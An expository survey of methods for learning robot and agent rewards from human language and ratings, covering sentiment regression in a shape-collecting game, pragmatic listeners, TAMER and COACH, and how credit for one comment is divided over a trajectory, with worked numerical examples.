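A safe bonus may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, found only a marginal gain in learning speed, though the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary ones. Klassen explains that a good potential approximates the return an agent can expect from each state. The transcript-trained BERT comes fairly close to this, since it learned to separate winning play from losing play. Deshpande and Fleisig did not try using its score as the potential, but doing so, with the potential set to zero at the end of the game, would remove the incentive to linger in promising-looking rooms.

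## Inferring a teacher's preferences from praise, criticism and description

Deshpande and Fleisig added sentiment to the reward itself, so their agent could earn reward just by reading pleasant text. Sumers and colleagues instead use sentiment as evidence about the reward function. A teacher who knows what is valuable watches the agent and comments on what it did. The agent then infers the reward weights that best explain the comments. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with comments in place of demonstrations. The agent acts on these weights and gets no reward for the praise, so it has no reason to seek praise for its own sake.

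### A game with hidden values

The researchers built an online game for two people, a learner and a teacher. The learner steers a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher can see the values. The learner has eight seconds to collect shapes, which is enough time to reach one corner. The teacher can then send chat messages for as long as they like before the next level, which has a new arrangement of shapes. Each pair plays ten levels.

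The game needs almost no planning. The learner chooses which corner to visit and which of the five shapes there to pick up, so there are only 124 possible trajectories. A low score therefore mostly means that the learner has misunderstood the teacher.

An object's colour determines whether it is good or bad, and its shape determines by how much. For one teacher, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers shuffled the three colours and three shapes to make 36 such patterns, so a learner could not assume that pink was good. An agent also can't just add a weight for "pink" to a weight for "square", because a square makes a good colour better and a bad colour worse. It needs a separate weight for each of the nine kinds of object.

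Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people, who formed 104 pairs and played 1,040 levels. Some learners ignored their teachers, and some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote about other things. The researchers kept these cases in the data, since a real household robot would also have to cope with such behavior.

Teachers gave evaluative feedback on 63% of levels, descriptive feedback on 34% and imperative feedback on 6%. These add up to more than 100% because some teachers mixed forms. Teachers tended to start by describing which shapes were good and move to plain praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on level 6, teachers went back to describing. Education researchers call this adjustment scaffolding. Imperative feedback was probably rare because it is easier to write "pink squares are good" than to spell out the best set of shapes in a particular corner. The percentages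 come from a trained classifier with an F1 score of 0.86, so the small figure for imperative feedback is approximate.

### From a comment to a weighted sum

As with the charging robot, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Sumers and colleagues model the sentiment of a comment in the same way:

sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w lists the teacher's weight for each feature, and f lists how much the comment is about each feature. The dot means multiplying each entry of f by the matching entry of w and adding the results. The learner can see the sentiment and work out f, so inferring w is a linear regression of sentiment on features.

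The program computes f differently for each form of comment. For evaluative feedback, it counts the objects the learner just collected. For imperative feedback, it counts the objects in the place the teacher named, even though the learner never went there. For descriptive feedback, it marks the features the teacher mentioned, regardless of what the learner did.

| Comment | Form | What the comment is about | Sentiment |
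|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it up excellent | Evaluative | The objects just collected | +17 |
| Not a good move | Evaluative | The objects just collected | −10 |
| Top left would have been better | Imperative | The objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| The light-blue squares are high valued | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
| I think Yellow is bad | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

The positive score for "Top left would have been better" does no harm here, because it goes to the objects in the top left corner. But "better" also implies that the learner's own choice was worse, and the regression doesn't use that information.

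The program splits messages at punctuation marks and treats each piece as a separate comment. A classifier, trained on the single words and adjacent word pairs in 685 labelled comments from pilot games, then decides which form the comment takes. Next, the program searches the comment for words on hand-written lists of terms for corners, colours and shapes. VADER supplies a sentiment score, which the program multiplies by 30. For instance, "bad" has a VADER value of −2.5, which gives a score of −0.54 and a final sentiment of −16.

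The program also rescales f so that its entries add up to 1. If the learner collected three pink squares and one yellow circle, f becomes (0.75, 0.25) instead of (3, 1). This gives each form of feedback equal weight, but it also makes sentiment a measure of the objects' average value, so "great job" raises the learner's estimate of that average by the same amount whether it collected one object or five. A teacher who gives more praise for collecting more objects will therefore mislead the learner slightly.

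### Two comments, step by step

Before any feedback, the learner starts with a normal distribution for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 25. The standard deviation is 5, so each weight has about a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10, the range players had seen in practice levels. The noise has a variance of one half, or a standard deviation of about 0.7. The researchers chose the noise variance and the scaling factor of 30 by trying combinations and keeping the one that worked best.

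The learner treats VADER's sentiment scores as far more exact than they are, because it assumes very little noise for a scale from −30 to 30. "Good" scores about 13 and "great" about 19, a gap of nearly eight standard deviations, though a teacher might use the two words interchangeably.

After each comment, the learner updates its estimate of the weights. Write s for the sentiment, w for the current estimate and Σ for the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each weight and how errors in different weights go together. Then

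gain = Σf / (fᵀΣf + 0.5)

new w = w + gain × (s − f · w)

new Σ = Σ − gain × (Σf)ᵀ

The bracketed expression in the second line is the surprise, the difference between the actual sentiment and the one the learner expected. The gain determines how far each weight moves in response.

Suppose there are only two features, pink squares and yellow circles. The learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher responds with praise that scores +17. The learner expected 0, so the surprise is 17. With f = (0.75, 0.25), Σf is (18.75, 6.25), and dividing by 16.125 gives a gain of about (1.16, 0.39). The weights become 19.8 for pink and 6.6 for yellow.

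The learner has wrongly credited yellow because a yellow circle was there when the praise came, but it is much less sure about yellow than about pink. The variance for pink has dropped from 25 to 3.2, while the variance for yellow has barely changed, at 22.6. The covariance between the two is now −7.3. It is negative because the learner knows the weighted sum of the two values better than it knows either value. Three quarters of pink plus one quarter of yellow should come to about 17, so if yellow is worth less than it seems, pink must be worth more.

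The teacher then says that yellow is bad, which scores −16. Now f is (0, 1), the learner expected 6.6, and the surprise is −22.6. The gain for yellow is 22.6 / 23.1, or 0.98, so yellow falls by 22.1. The gain for pink is −7.3 / 23.1, or −0.31. Because this gain and the surprise are both negative, pink rises by 7.1.

| | Pink | Yellow | Expected sentiment for the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
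| After the praise | 19.8 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| After "Yellow is bad" | 26.9 | −15.5 | 16.3 |

The learner's estimate for pink squares rises, although the teacher has not mentioned them, because its estimates must still fit the earlier praise. If only the estimate for yellow had fallen, the expected sentiment for the trajectory would have dropped to about 11, well short of the 17 the teacher gave. To have been that pleased despite a bad yellow circle, the teacher must like pink squares a lot.

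This reasoning is sound if the teacher took the yellow circle into account when giving praise. If the teacher overlooked the circle, or was only praising the pink squares, the estimate for pink should not have risen. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it spreads one score over everything the learner collected.

A weight of 26.9 is also far above the true maximum of 10, though this matters less because doubling every weight would leave the best trajectory unchanged. In the real game, "yellow" covers three kinds of object, so the comment lowers the weights of all three.

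Before each level, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its current distribution, instead of using its best estimate, and picks the best trajectory for those weights. After the praise, about one draw in twelve would give yellow a negative weight, and the learner would then leave yellow circles behind. An uncertain learner therefore tries different trajectories, which gives the teacher a chance to correct it.

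### What teachers leave unsaid

Sumers and colleagues call the learner described so far "literal" because it uses only the sentiment that VADER finds in the words. Their "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that speakers say no more than they need to and keep to what is relevant.

Teachers often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles". VADER gives these a score of 0, but the teachers usually meant that the corner or the circles were good. The pragmatic learner therefore changes any neutral score to +15. This should help considerably, because the regression would otherwise treat a neutral remark about pink circles as strong evidence that they are worth nothing.

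The default works because of how people talked in this game. VADER also gives the complaint "but then it breaks" a score of 0, so the pragmatic learner would treat it as praise.

The other assumption is that teachers mention what matters, so features they leave out are not worth pursuing. After each ordinary update, the learner makes a second one with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the comment was not about. The researchers describe the result as a gradual decay in the weights of unmentioned features. With the noise and rescaling used for ordinary comments, one such update would move the weights of eight unmentioned features from 0 to about −26 each, so their program presumably weakens it.

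A score of −30 is also the lowest possible sentiment, so unmentioned objects look harmful when they may only be unimportant. In an eight-second game, a learner loses little by ignoring objects that nobody has recommended. It would lose more if its teacher praised a different good object each time, since each comment would lower the scores of the objects praised earlier.

### A network trained on finished games

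The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the teacher's weights directly, without sentiment scores or rules for the three forms of feedback. It takes the words of a comment and a count of the objects the learner collected, and outputs nine weights, one for each kind of object. They compare this to training a cleaning robot in the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner.

The small network represents each word as a list of 30 numbers, averages these lists over the comment, and passes the average and the object counts through one hidden layer of 128 units. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted weights and the true ones.

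Most games in the collection had high scores, so a network trained on all of them might have learned to interpret any comment as positive. To prevent this, the researchers discarded high-scoring games until the numbers of high- and low-scoring games were equal, which left 388 levels from 98 teachers. They then made 36 versions of each level by swapping colours and shapes in both the comment and the objects. If pink and blue are swapped, "pink is good" becomes "blue is good", and the true weights change accordingly. They tested the network only on teachers and patterns of values that were not in its training data.

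Over several levels, the program treats each prediction as a noisy measurement of the weights, which is close to averaging the predictions. Because it updates each weight separately, it can't use a later comment to reinterpret earlier praise, as the regression did with the yellow circle.

### Scores with live teachers

To test the three artificial learners, Sumers and colleagues recruited another 148 people and had each teach one learner for ten levels. They also replayed the comments from the original games to each learner. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

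| Learner | Replayed comments | Live teachers | Number of live teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

The researchers tested these differences with one regression on the live and replayed results together. The pragmatic learner scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and 11.5 points higher than the network (3.7 to 19.4). The network scored an estimated 3.8 points lower than the literal learner, but the interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 4.3 higher, so the difference could be chance.

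Taken together, the two sentiment-based learners did significantly better than the network (p < 0.001). But with live teachers, the literal learner and the network performed about equally, so the overall advantage comes from the pragmatic learner and from the replayed comments. The benefit of the pragmatic assumptions is better supported, since it is about 8 points in both conditions. The researchers tested the two assumptions only as a pair, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

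Live teaching had no significant effect on its own, but its advantage grew as the levels went on. This makes sense because a live teacher responds to the learner's own choices, while the replayed comments were about someone else's.

The pragmatic learner's score of 42.8 is close to the human learners' 44.3, but the two are only loosely comparable. Human learners saw their score after each level, so they could learn something about the values even if the teacher wrote nothing. The artificial learners had only the comments, which put them at a disadvantage. But the human learners had to steer the robot against the clock, and some ignored their teachers. The two groups of teachers also came from different recruitment websites. Even the human learners got less than half the available points, so scoring close to them does not mean that the pragmatic learner understood its teachers well.

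### Which comments taught the most

In another test, the researchers drew comments at random from all the teachers in the original games, along with the trajectory each comment was about. After every comment, the learner played 100 new levels. The researchers ran this test once with all the comments and then separately for each form of feedback.

| Learner | All comments | Evaluative | Descriptive | Imperative |
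|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

All three learners did better with a mixture of teachers than with a single one, probably because one teacher's odd habits matter less in a mixture. The network gained the most. It did better than the literal learner with the mixture, after doing worse on replayed comments and equally well in live teaching. Which of the two methods looked better therefore depended on the test. The live result is the most relevant, since people would teach a real robot live.

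The learner learned least from imperative feedback. "Top left" refers to a corner of a level that is already over, and the program has to credit everything in that corner even if the teacher wanted only two of the objects. The network has no score for imperative feedback. Its input includes what the learner collected but not the layout of the level, so it cannot determine what was in the top left corner.

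The pragmatic assumptions helped with every form of feedback, especially descriptive feedback, where they added 17.6 points. The network did best on evaluative feedback. Nobody had programmed the different forms into it, but it learned to apply praise to the objects the learner had collected and to link words such as "pink" to pink objects, whatever the learner had done.

The network failed on descriptive feedback with negative sentiment, such as "yellow is bad". Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of words, which discards their order. "Pink is good, yellow is bad" and "yellow is good, pink is bad" contain the same words, so the network receives the same input for both and can't interpret both correctly. This can't be the full explanation, since "yellow is bad" is clear even without word order. But the network would have to learn that "bad" reverses the meaning of "yellow",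 and 388 levels may not have included enough examples. The sentiment-based learners don't have to learn this, because VADER's word list already marks "bad" as negative.

The sentiment-based learners rely on hand-written word lists. To recognize pink, the program looks for words such as "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet". This works in a game with three colours, three outlines and four corners, which the researchers chose to be easy to name. For a household robot, someone would have to write lists for every room, object and activity that an owner might mention, and retrain the classifier that sorts comments by form. The network also requires some of this work, because the researchers used a similar synonym list to swap colours and shapes in its training data.

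### When people instruct and when they describe

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) replaced the pragmatic learner's rule-of-thumb assumptions with an explicit model of how a helpful speaker chooses what to say. In its example, a guide sends tourists out to pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1".

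The right choice depends on how many patches of mushrooms the tourist will visit, which the researchers call the horizon, H. The guide can see the first patch but not the others. The value of a remark is

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

In a made-up example, suppose an instruction earns 2 points in this patch but 0.2 in each future one, where the same mushroom may not grow, while a description earns 1.5 points now and 1 in each future patch. With one patch, the instruction is better. With four, the description is better, averaging about 1.13 points per patch compared with 0.65 for the instruction. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, had already shown this switch from instructions to descriptions in simulations.

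People also switch between instructions and descriptions. The researchers had 99 participants advise 28 tourists each, for a total of 2,772 remarks. Each tourist had one, two or four patches to visit. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions to the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both.

This fits the earlier game, where teachers knew a new arrangement was coming after each level and seldom gave instructions. But the theory covers only instructions and descriptions, so it can't explain why praise and criticism were the most common feedback in that game. Participants in the mushroom study also chose their remarks from drop-down menus, so the program never had to work out what a sentence was about.

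A listener can invert the speaker model by estimating, for each possible set of weights, how likely a helpful guide with those weights would be to make the remark. It can infer the horizon in the same way. An instruction suggests that the guide has only the current patch in mind, so the listener shouldn't generalize much from it, while a description suggests that the guide wants the lesson to apply beyond that patch.

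Sumers and colleagues measured how well each listener would choose in future patches after a single remark. A literal listener earned 0.79 points on average. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. A listener that knew the true horizon earned slightly less, 0.93, apparently because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. A listener that infers the horizon can partly allow for this.

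The listeners could also keep learning from the mushrooms they picked. After 25 choices, an agent without advice had lost 12.14 points compared with always picking the best mushroom. The literal listener had lost 10.23, and the listener that inferred the horizon had lost 9.55. So even one remark helped, and most of the benefit came from understanding it literally.

The gains from reasoning about the speaker came mainly from instructions. For descriptions, the model predicted that a guide would exaggerate if this led the tourist to a better mushroom, for example by calling spotted mushrooms +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true statement instead. A listener model that assumed honesty could therefore infer more from descriptions than this one did.

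### Why someone says "the JetBlue flight"

Many remarks both instruct and describe. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied a booking game in which a customer asks for one of three flights. If the customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone might suggest that the customer prefers expensive flights. The wording makes this less likely, since the customer could have said "the expensive flight" instead.

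Their model assumes that a speaker chooses words partly to identify the right flight and partly to describe their preferences, with equal weight on each. Suppose for illustration that a customer is equally likely to prefer JetBlue or expensive flights, and that naming the airline or the price identifies the flight equally well. The first part of the model then gives each phrase a probability of 0.5. If people describe their true preference 80% of the time, a customer who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. For a customer who likes expensive flights, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. After hearing the phrase, the listener is 65% sure that the customer likes JetBlue. A method that considered only which flight the customer wanted would still be at 50%.

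Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 free-form remarks from pairs of people and tested how often the inferred preferences led to the right choice among three new flights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence used | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the customer wanted | 52.8% |
| Only how the customer described it | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The wording was more informative than the choice, and adding the choice improved accuracy by only 1.3 points. Descriptions helped most early on, because people mentioned their strongest preferences first and then kept repeating them. But each new choice of flight revealed something about features the customer hadn't mentioned, which a learner that relied only on comments would miss.

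Accuracy could have reached 62.9% if the researchers had known in advance whether the choice or the wording was the better guide to each remark. But it is hard to tell from "i like the cheap jetblue flight" whether the customer likes JetBlue or is only pointing out which flight they mean. The program also has to identify the flight before it can learn from the choice, and it picked the right one only 74% of the time.

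### Unmentioned features and word lists

The pragmatic learner in the shape-collecting game lowered the weights of features that the teacher left out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, instead treat unmentioned features as irrelevant, which is the more natural interpretation. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer, which features matter to the choice, and which mushroom is better on each of those features.

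The program uses a person's answer about which features matter to create extra training examples. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and says that only the first feature matters. They should then also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1), so the program adds that comparison to the data. With six features, it can add up to 31 new comparisons for every real one if only one feature matters, and up to seven if three matter.

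The program therefore learns more from each answer. In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning did, and the advantage was greatest when few features mattered. People who answered the extra questions didn't report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but with only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

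Peng and colleagues also dropped the hand-written word lists. When they applied the method to the flight remarks, they gave the language model GPT-4 each remark with a list of all the features and asked which features were relevant. GPT-4 can recognize "violet" as a kind of pink, or "layover" as a stop, without anyone listing the synonyms. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues still included a sentiment baseline in their 2026 experiment, but a developer starting today would have little reason to write the lists by hand.

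Language models can also help when a person doesn't say what a comment is about. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug across a table and says only "Stay away". The robot has to work out whether this means away from the laptop, the table or the person. The researchers give a language model the remark, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration detours around the laptop, the model can conclude that the person meant the laptop. If several interpretations fit, the program keeps all of them as training examples.

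Another language model then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant, in this case the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. Hwang and colleagues add random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalize the reward model if its output changes. This trains the reward model to ignore these numbers, but it can still use one if the demonstrations strongly indicate that the number matters. If the numbers were deleted instead, one mistake by the language model would remove information the robot needs.

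Their method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that learn from demonstrations and language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. In the simulated experiments, the preferences came from a program that combined five features, such as distance from the laptop. Both this method and that of Peng and colleagues use language to find out which features matter, and demonstrations or choices to find out whether the person wants more or less of each. Neither measures sentiment, so they avoid VADER's mistakes, but the person has to give demonstrations or make choices as well as comment.

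## The assumption that one sentiment fits a whole trajectory

A person who says "Great job" doesn't specify which step earned the praise, so a program that turns the remark into a reward needs a rule for dividing that reward among the steps. The simplest rule is to treat all the steps alike. This is the uniform-sentiment assumption, which has a strong version and a weaker one.

In the strong version of this assumption, the program assigns the comment's sentiment score as the reward for every state the agent visited. If a comment on a ten-step trajectory scores 0.6, all ten states get a reward of 0.6. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used this rule as a baseline in their experiment and attributed it to Sumers and colleagues.

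But Sumers and colleagues made a weaker assumption. Their regression requires only that the features of the whole trajectory, multiplied by the teacher's weights, roughly add up to the score, so the weights can differ. After praise for three pink squares and a yellow circle, the regression estimated weights of 19.8 for pink and 6.6 for yellow, while the strong version would have given both 17. The regression also makes this assumption only for evaluative comments. The baseline's results therefore don't show how well the regression would have done.

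### How little a label depends on its own state

Suppose a person watches a trajectory of T steps and gives a score that is exactly the average reward:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Under the strong version, this score becomes the label for every state. A state's own reward makes up only 1/T of its label, and the other steps determine the rest. If T is 10, good states are worth 1 and bad states are worth 0, the labels can come out almost backwards:

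| State | Other nine states | True reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | All good | 0 | 0.9 |
| Good | All bad | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that learns from these labels will seek out the bad state and avoid the good one, even though the person made no mistake and the program interpreted the comment correctly.

Repeated visits help if the other steps vary. Suppose each of the other nine states is good or bad with equal probability. A good state's labels then average 0.55 and a bad state's 0.45, so the averages rank the states correctly, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Individual labels vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.15. The agent needs about 18 visits to each state before the gap is twice its standard error, whereas one visit is enough with a correct state-level label. For a trajectory of T steps, the agent needs 2(T − 1) visits to each state, or 98 when T is 50.

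Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) used this averaging deliberately in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, for tasks in which the reward arrives late. They gave each action in each state the average return of all the trajectories that included it, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In one test, an agent took 150 steps on a 50 × 50 grid and then received a reward based on how close to the goal it had finished. In the course of 15,000 attempts, sensible rewards emerged along the diagonal from the start to the goal, and the agent did better than one that learned from the final reward alone. The estimates stayed imprecise in the two corners off the route, but this did little harm because the agent had no need to go there. Uniform labels can therefore work, but this test used far more attempts than people will comment on.

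Even that many comments would not help if a bad state nearly always appeared among good ones. If a robot scrapes the door frame every time it enters the living room, the door frame will keep getting labels near 0.9. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) explains that uniform labelling amounts to training a reward model to reconstruct the whole return from any single step, which penalizes differences between the steps' rewards. Its method instead trains the model to reconstruct the return from a random subset of steps, and larger subsets weaken the penalty.

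### Which states the scores can separate

A regression can find the bad state by comparing trajectories. If the robot repeats the route but replaces the bad state with a good one, the average rises from 0.9 to 1.0. Multiplying that difference by the ten states in the route gives 1, the gap between the two states.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, worked this out for the general case, in which the agent learns only the total reward of each trajectory. Let D be a table with a row for each trajectory and a column for each pair of state and action, recording how often the agent took that action in that state. Let y list the total rewards. The estimated rewards are then

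r = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimates moderate when there is little data.

If two states always occur together in the data, their columns are identical and the regression can learn only the sum of their rewards. If one is worth 1 and the other 0, it estimates about 0.5 for each, however many comments it gets. This error matters only if the agent could visit one state without the other. A single comment that names one of the states would be enough to separate their rewards.

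Each new trajectory also supplies at most one equation. The agent in Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' experiment moved around a grid of 50 cells, each with its own reward, and received four comments, which left at least 46 of the 50 rewards undetermined. This helps explain why, in that experiment, correct trajectory-level scores left more than twice as much error as correct state-level scores. The shape-collecting game had only nine weights to learn, so four comments left at least five undetermined, and nine suitably different trajectories could determine them all. Pink squares also turn up in every new level, so their weight can be reused, whereas a grid cell's reward applies only to that cell. Repeated praise for the same trajectory, such as "great job" and then "keep it up", only gives the regression the same equation again.

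An agent that always takes the best-looking route may also keep producing the same equation. Suppose untried cells start at 0.5, and a route with nine good cells and one bad one gets a label of 0.9. The route looks better than anything untried, so the agent keeps taking it and never learns which cell is bad. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by making the agent explore, either by favouring routes with uncertain rewards or by acting on rewards drawn at random from the plausible ones. The agent's total shortfall against the best policy then grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average shortfall halves when the number of attempts quadruples.

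### A comment with two halves

Sumers and colleagues' program would split "The start is good, but the end is bad" at the comma, which seems to keep both judgements. VADER scores "The start is good" at 0.44 and "but the end is bad" at −0.70, which become about 13 and −21 when multiplied by 30.

But if the program classifies both halves as evaluative, it matches each of them to the whole trajectory. The regression then has two equations with the same left-hand side:

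f · w = 13

f · w = −21

No weights can fit both, so the estimate ends up near their average, −4. The teacher praised one part of the trajectory and criticized another, but the estimate rates the whole trajectory as slightly bad.

Splitting the comment helps only if the program can work out which steps each part is about. If a ten-step trajectory were split into two equal halves, the first five steps would get 13 and the last five −21. Steps within each half would still get the same label, but a state's own reward would make up a fifth of its label instead of a tenth.

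### Using the timing of praise

When a person reacts while the agent is acting, the timing of the reaction can narrow down which step it is about. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses this timing in TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER treats each key press as feedback on a single step and estimates the probability that it refers to each recent step.

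In Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that people take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a key press comes just as a step ends, the credit is as follows:

| Time of the step before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
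| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |
| Earlier | 0 |

TAMER then multiplies each step's features by that step's share of the credit, adds up the results, and adjusts its weights to better predict the feedback from the sum. Sumers and colleagues' regression is similar, but it spreads the credit over the whole trajectory instead of three recent steps.

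A TAMER agent chooses the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most, without adding up future approval. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, when most other learning programs had barely started to improve. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better at first than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which caught up after about five attempts when tuned for longer training.

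The Tetris result does not test the division of credit, because the pieces fell slowly enough for people to judge each placement separately. Timing also helps little with written comments. The teachers in the shape-collecting game wrote theirs after the level ended, so the delay did not show which shape they had in mind.

### Praise for doing better than before

Even a score that applies to only one step may not measure how good that step was. Using scores as rewards requires people to judge absolute quality, use the same scale as one another, and ignore what the agent did before.

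Differences in scale can change what an agent does. Suppose a polite teacher in the shape-collecting game adds 5 to every score. Because the features in each comment add up to 1, the regression raises every weight by 5. A yellow circle worth −2 now appears to be worth 3, so the learner starts collecting them. The shift would be harmless if every trajectory had the same number of objects. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a method that uses only the order of people's ratings, so it doesn't require a measure of how much better "great" is than "good". It consistently did better than an earlier rating-based method in a study with robot tasks, although participants' ratings varied widely. A strict person and a lenient one can still disagree on where "good" begins when only the order is used.

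Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous praise).

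For two attempts, the dog was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the shortest safe route). On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that attempt:

| Behaviour on the first two attempts | Mean feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
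| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't, so averaging their scores would reveal little about the step itself. Dividing the scores more carefully among steps would not help either, because participants had already judged each step separately.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an advantage, which is the return expected from an action minus the return expected from the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of the middle action depends on what the agent usually does:

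| Usual action | Expected return | Advantage of the middle action |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +5 |
| Middle | 5 | 0 |
| Best | 10 | −5 |

This also explains why trainers praise a good action less once the agent has learned it. As the agent learns to take the best action every time, that action's advantage falls from 10 to 0.

The dog experiment fits this account only partly. On its third attempt, a dog that had already taken the detour twice did no better or worse than usual, so the feedback should have been about zero, not −18.3. Participants may also have been comparing the dog's route with the best one. Some support for this comes from Knox and colleagues (2022), cited in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They found that regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, predicted people's choices between clips better than summed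 reward did.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. Positive feedback makes the agent more likely to repeat an action, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback changes nothing. COACH does not store the feedback as a reward. They compared it with TAMER on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later gave it a single, smaller reward for the same thing. TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still to match the smaller one, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it.

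COACH also lets the trainer choose how far back a reward credits the robot's actions. With a reward of +1, the credit shrinks by 5% for each step back in time, so an action from a second earlier gets about a fifth of the full credit. With a reward of +4, it shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so an action from a minute earlier still gets 83%. The trainer gave +4 after using the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder, when the whole sequence deserved praise. A +4 reward therefore comes close to the assumption that one sentiment fits the whole trajectory, but the trainer decides when to apply it.

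The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. It learned the three simple ones with TAMER but failed at the two that combined several skills. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an untrained owner would do.

Bahrpeyma agrees in a 2026 review that such feedback is better treated as an advantage than as a reward. The distinction matters less if the agent's policy stays fixed while people comment. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any one policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. This works because an advantage equals the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus whose potential is the expected return from each state. But pooling comments from throughout an agent's training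 mixes advantages measured against different policies, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### When one score is enough

One score per trajectory is a reasonable label when the steps are similar. For example, "It is terrible" fits nearly every step of a robot that drove into the wrong room and stayed there. One score per trajectory is also reasonable when trajectories are short, or when the agent can gather many scores on varied trajectories.

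Jia and colleagues give the most favourable theoretical result. They fit step rewards to the total rewards of whole trajectories by least squares, much as Efroni and colleagues do, and show that the error in estimating a policy's return is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories and C measures how rarely the data include the steps that the policy would take. (This leaves out a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.) Doubling the length of the trajectories could therefore require eight times as many of them for the same accuracy. This is a moderate cost compared with exponential growth, and Jia and colleagues conclude that whole-trajectory scores are not fundamentally harder to learn from than step scores. Their guarantee depends on C being small, which rules out the problem of states that always occur together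 in the data but that a new policy could separate.

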